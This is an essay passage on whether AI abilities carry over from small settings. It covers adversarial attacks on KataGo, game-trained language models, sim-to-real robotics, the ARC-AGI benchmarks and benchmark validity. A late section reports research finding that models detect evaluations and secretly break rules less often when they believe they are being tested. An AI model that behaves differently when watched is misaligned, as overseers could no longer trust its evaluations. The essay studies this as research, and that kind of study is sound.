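KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any person and learned mostly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, later extended) trained a second network purely to beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second network lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounds it, and KataGo does not defend the group until it is too late.

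The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move. It was also simple enough that one of the researchers, who knew Go well, learned it through practice and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this helped but didn't solve the problem. After some further training, an attacking network won 65 percent of its games against the version from December 2023. The developers then added its games to KataGo's training. Another attacker, which used a bigger and more oblong ring, beat the version from May 2024, and still won 56 percent of the time when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. The attackers varied the stones inside the ring, a change that makes little difference to correct play, and a person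 can easily handle all of these shapes.

Papert would have warned against holding KataGo to too high a standard. No human champion has faced an opponent that could practice endlessly against an unchanging copy of the champion, and perhaps such an opponent would find tricks that work on people too. KataGo also remains much stronger than any person in ordinary games. But the result shows that a program can play excellently by using something less general than the rule it seems to follow. A beginner who has learned when a group of stones is in danger can apply this to a ring, a line or a lump, whereas KataGo needed examples of rings and then examples of other rings.

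### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

Deep Blue's skill at chess did not carry over to other tasks, but some recent systems do seem to improve at other tasks by playing games. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes language models trained with rewards for winning three simple games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a small negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. Their scores on reasoning tests rose, although this extra training contained no mathematics.

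Kuhn poker suggests how this could happen. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Suppose a player holds the middle card, and her opponent bets another chip. He always bets with the high card and bluffs half the time with the low one. His two possible cards were equally likely, so he is bluffing in one case out of three. If she matches the bet, she gains the three chips in the pot a third of the time and loses one chip otherwise. She should match it, because she gains 3 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = ⅓ of a chip on average. The same expected-value calculation appears in many problems unrelated to cards.

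The experimenters counted how often three habits of reasoning appeared in 290 records of games and in 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems.

| Habit of reasoning | In games, late in training | In mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Looking for a pattern | 35% | 45% |
| Calculating an expected value | 78% | 28% |

The low figure for expected values isn't a failure, since most mathematics problems don't require calculating them. But we can't tell from these counts whether the habits caused the better scores. A language model is trained on a great deal of mathematics before it plays its first game, so it may already have been able to work through cases, and the games may only have made it do so more often.

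Winning is also a crude training signal, because a model gets the same reward whether it won by careful analysis or by a trick that works only in tic-tac-toe. *Stratagem* (2026) gives this as a reason why training on games can fail to carry over to other tasks, and describes a method that gives extra weight to games in which the model reasoned in ways that would be useful elsewhere. It reports strong gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming, especially on competition problems that take many steps. The designers therefore decide which of the model's habits to reinforce, much as Winston decided which features of an arch his program could notice. They no longer rely on the game alone to teach something general.

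Even so, these results count against a strict reading of Dreyfus's four areas. He accepted success in one area as evidence about another only if the two activities work in similar ways. Playing poker and solving equations may well be similar in this sense for a language model, because it does both by writing out its reasoning in words.

### Virtual worlds and real robots

*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent from Google DeepMind that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. It takes instructions in ordinary language, looks at the screen and operates the controls. It is built on Gemini, Google's language model, and can carry out instructions in games it was not trained on.

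This is real transfer, but it is hard to say where the ability comes from. Gemini had learned from text and pictures about practically everything before it played any game. Video games also resemble one another more than real places do, because people design them for players who expect doors to open and trees to yield wood. SIMA 2 is therefore better evidence that broad training helps in a small world than that learning many small worlds produces a broad ability.

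Robots offer a cleaner comparison, because a network trained only on a simulated hand has not also learned from a library of text. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with one robot hand, then connected the network to a real hand. An ordinary algorithm chose the moves, so the network had to learn only how to handle the cube. Because no simulator reproduces friction and the elasticity of rubber exactly, OpenAI randomly varied the size of the cube, the friction and many other properties, and widened the range as the network improved. The real hand solved the cube in about 60 percent of trials when it needed 15 turns, and in 20 percent when the cube was as scrambled as possible. It could continue when researchers put a rubber glove on it or prodded it with a toy giraffe, neither of which had appeared in the simulation.

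The same lesson applies here as with the stereo networks trained on floating chairs. If a network has learned to handle thousands of kinds of friction, the real world can be one more variation.

In 2023 a group at the University of Zurich raced a drone called Swift against three human champions, and it won 15 of 25 races. Swift had learned to fly in a simulator, which the group corrected with measurements from real flights. Its skill carried over to a real course, but the group had chosen that course beforehand, and Swift depended on the surroundings looking much as they had when the group collected its data. A change in the lighting that a human pilot would hardly notice could make it fail.

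### What the ARC puzzles were for

All these experiments start from one setting and look for transfer to another. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to build a test that would directly measure the ability to cope with new tasks. In his ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, to fill every enclosed hole with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the rules rely only on things nearly everyone knows, such as what an object is and how to count.

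ARC is openly a micro-world. Chollet wanted to test how well a system learns, independently of what it already knows, which is a reason Marr might have respected. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the tests, picks tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can find any more such tasks. For each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, at least two people found the solution within two attempts.

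The gap was large at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best scored 24 percent on the hidden puzzles. A year later the gap had closed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 percent and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent. Competitors had to work offline with limited computing power, so they could not use the largest commercial models.

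*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write small programs that turn a puzzle's first grid into its second, and test them on the examples. Another copy reviews the results and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than to any single one.

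Other entrants solved some of the puzzles with far fewer resources. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic program that searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, though Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to symbolic AI alone. Faisal mentions a network trained from scratch that reached 35.69 percent with 76 million connections, which is tiny by current standards. It seems that at least a third of the puzzles can be solved without any knowledge of the wider world.

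### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released a harder test, described in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of hundreds of small games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to try things, see what happens, guess what counts as winning, and use what it has learned on harder levels. People had solved every game, but the best AI systems scored 0.26 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation reviewed 160 attempts that spring by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that both still scored below 1 percent.

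This comes closer to Dreyfus's condition than most tests do, because the player must find out for itself which features of a game matter. It meets the condition only partly, because the games are small and everything in them has a purpose.

The scores then rose very quickly, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The same model had just proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks of points and lines. The official harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize old material, it solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

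Chollet partly accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that a harness built for the benchmark is not allowed, but general settings that any customer can use are fair. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. The table gives each model's best score. The GPT-6 Astra score comes from the foundation's September report, and the others come from Faisal.

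| Model | Standard harness | Maker's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. It also reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the pieces and plan its moves. Minsky and Papert had said that all thinking works like this. Astra is a network that wrote its own symbolic descriptions without being programmed with any, but the games were small enough for such descriptions to be complete.

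The designers regard ARC-AGI-2 as effectively solved and are preparing a fourth test for early 2027 that will require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. They also think the same abilities (setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring) lie behind both success on ARC-AGI-3 and this year's major mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude.

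GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the second conclusion well. The model was already proving hard theorems when its official score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was low. Either mathematics doesn't need the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, or the model had them all along and the harness hid them. OpenAI's experiment favors the harness explanation, which raises the question of how well the test measures those abilities.

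The first conclusion is easier to accept, though it changes what a perfect score can mean. The foundation's own definition of general intelligence requires that nobody can find *any* task that people do easily and machines do badly. A machine that solves one collection of tasks may still do badly on others that people find easy.

### Does the test measure what it is named for?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, as they can height, so they need other grounds for trusting a test of either. Bean and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found common weaknesses in how researchers define abilities, choose tasks and score answers. Only about 16 percent of the studies used statistical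 tests to compare models.

Bean and colleagues break construct validity into several parts. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure of the ability. It has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of that ability. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of tests for similar abilities, and discriminant validity if they don't agree with those of tests for different abilities.

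SHRDLU's exchange about who owns the pyramid has good face validity because it sounds like a conversation about property. Its content validity is very poor, and Simon and Dreyfus objected to this without using the term.

Convergent validity can be put into numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from a simple model in which each test score is partly due to a hidden ability and partly to the peculiarities of the test:

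*score on test j* = *λ*ⱼ × *ability* + *error*ⱼ

*λ*ⱼ measures how strongly test *j* reflects the ability. If scores and ability are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *λ*s. Two mathematics tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If the correlation is much lower, at least one of the tests is measuring something besides mathematics.

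High correlations alone don't show that two tests measure the same ability, because larger and newer models tend to be better at everything. Scores on a mathematics test may correlate with history scores almost as strongly as with scores on another mathematics test. To show that the test measures mathematics, its makers need its scores to correlate more strongly with those on other mathematics tests than with those on tests of anything else.

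On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 percent when it keeps its own reasoning between moves and 70 percent when it doesn't. If the test is meant to measure a model's ability to adapt, the lower score also reflects the effects of forgetting. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago when they play a game, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison with them. The two setups measure different things, so an ARC-AGI-3 score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

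### When a model knows it is being tested

Tests of ability are harder to fake than tests of behavior, because a system can't solve a puzzle by pretending. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to distinguish test material from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test in about 83 percent of random pairs of one test and one real record, compared with 92 percent for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models secretly broke rules less often when they believed they were being tested.

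Language models add a new obstacle to generalizing from a small setting to the world. A model may behave well in a simulated office because it has noticed that the office is simulated, whereas the blocks in Winograd's program couldn't notice that they were being observed. In that case, making the simulation more detailed won't help unless it also becomes harder to recognize.

### What separated the cases

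The apparent similarity of two settings is a poor guide to whether an ability will carry over. The orbit network failed at force, even though force seems closely related to orbital motion. The models that had played tic-tac-toe and the other games got better at competition mathematics, which seems to have little in common with tic-tac-toe.

It matters more whether the training required what the new task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained their network to predict the next position, which it could do without working out the force. The Othello network could choose legal moves even when its internal picture of the board was partly wrong. In OpenAI's simulator, by contrast, a hand that couldn't cope with a slippery cube dropped it, so the network had to learn what it would need in reality. Liu and colleagues got their network to work out the force by training it in a way that made the force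 necessary.

The variety of training conditions also matters. KataGo had played an enormous number of games, but against opponents like itself, which probably gave it little practice with enclosed rings. The robot hand was trained on fewer tasks but under far more conditions. Swift's builders had prepared it for the differences they had measured between simulated and real flight, but not for a change in lighting.

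The language models had a further advantage because they had already learned from vast amounts of text. This was true of SIMA 2, the game-playing models of *SPIRAL* and the systems that solved ARC-AGI-3. Their results show that a small world can draw out or sharpen an ability, but not that it could have supplied the ability, which is what the builders of the blocks world had hoped for.

Finally, the results depend on who chooses the new cases. Vafa and colleagues drew their unseen solar systems from the same simulator as the training ones, and the orbit network predicted their paths very accurately. The people who attacked KataGo searched for positions it would get wrong. An average over ordinary games would never have revealed the ring, and nobody has yet searched as hard for weaknesses in most systems that now look general.
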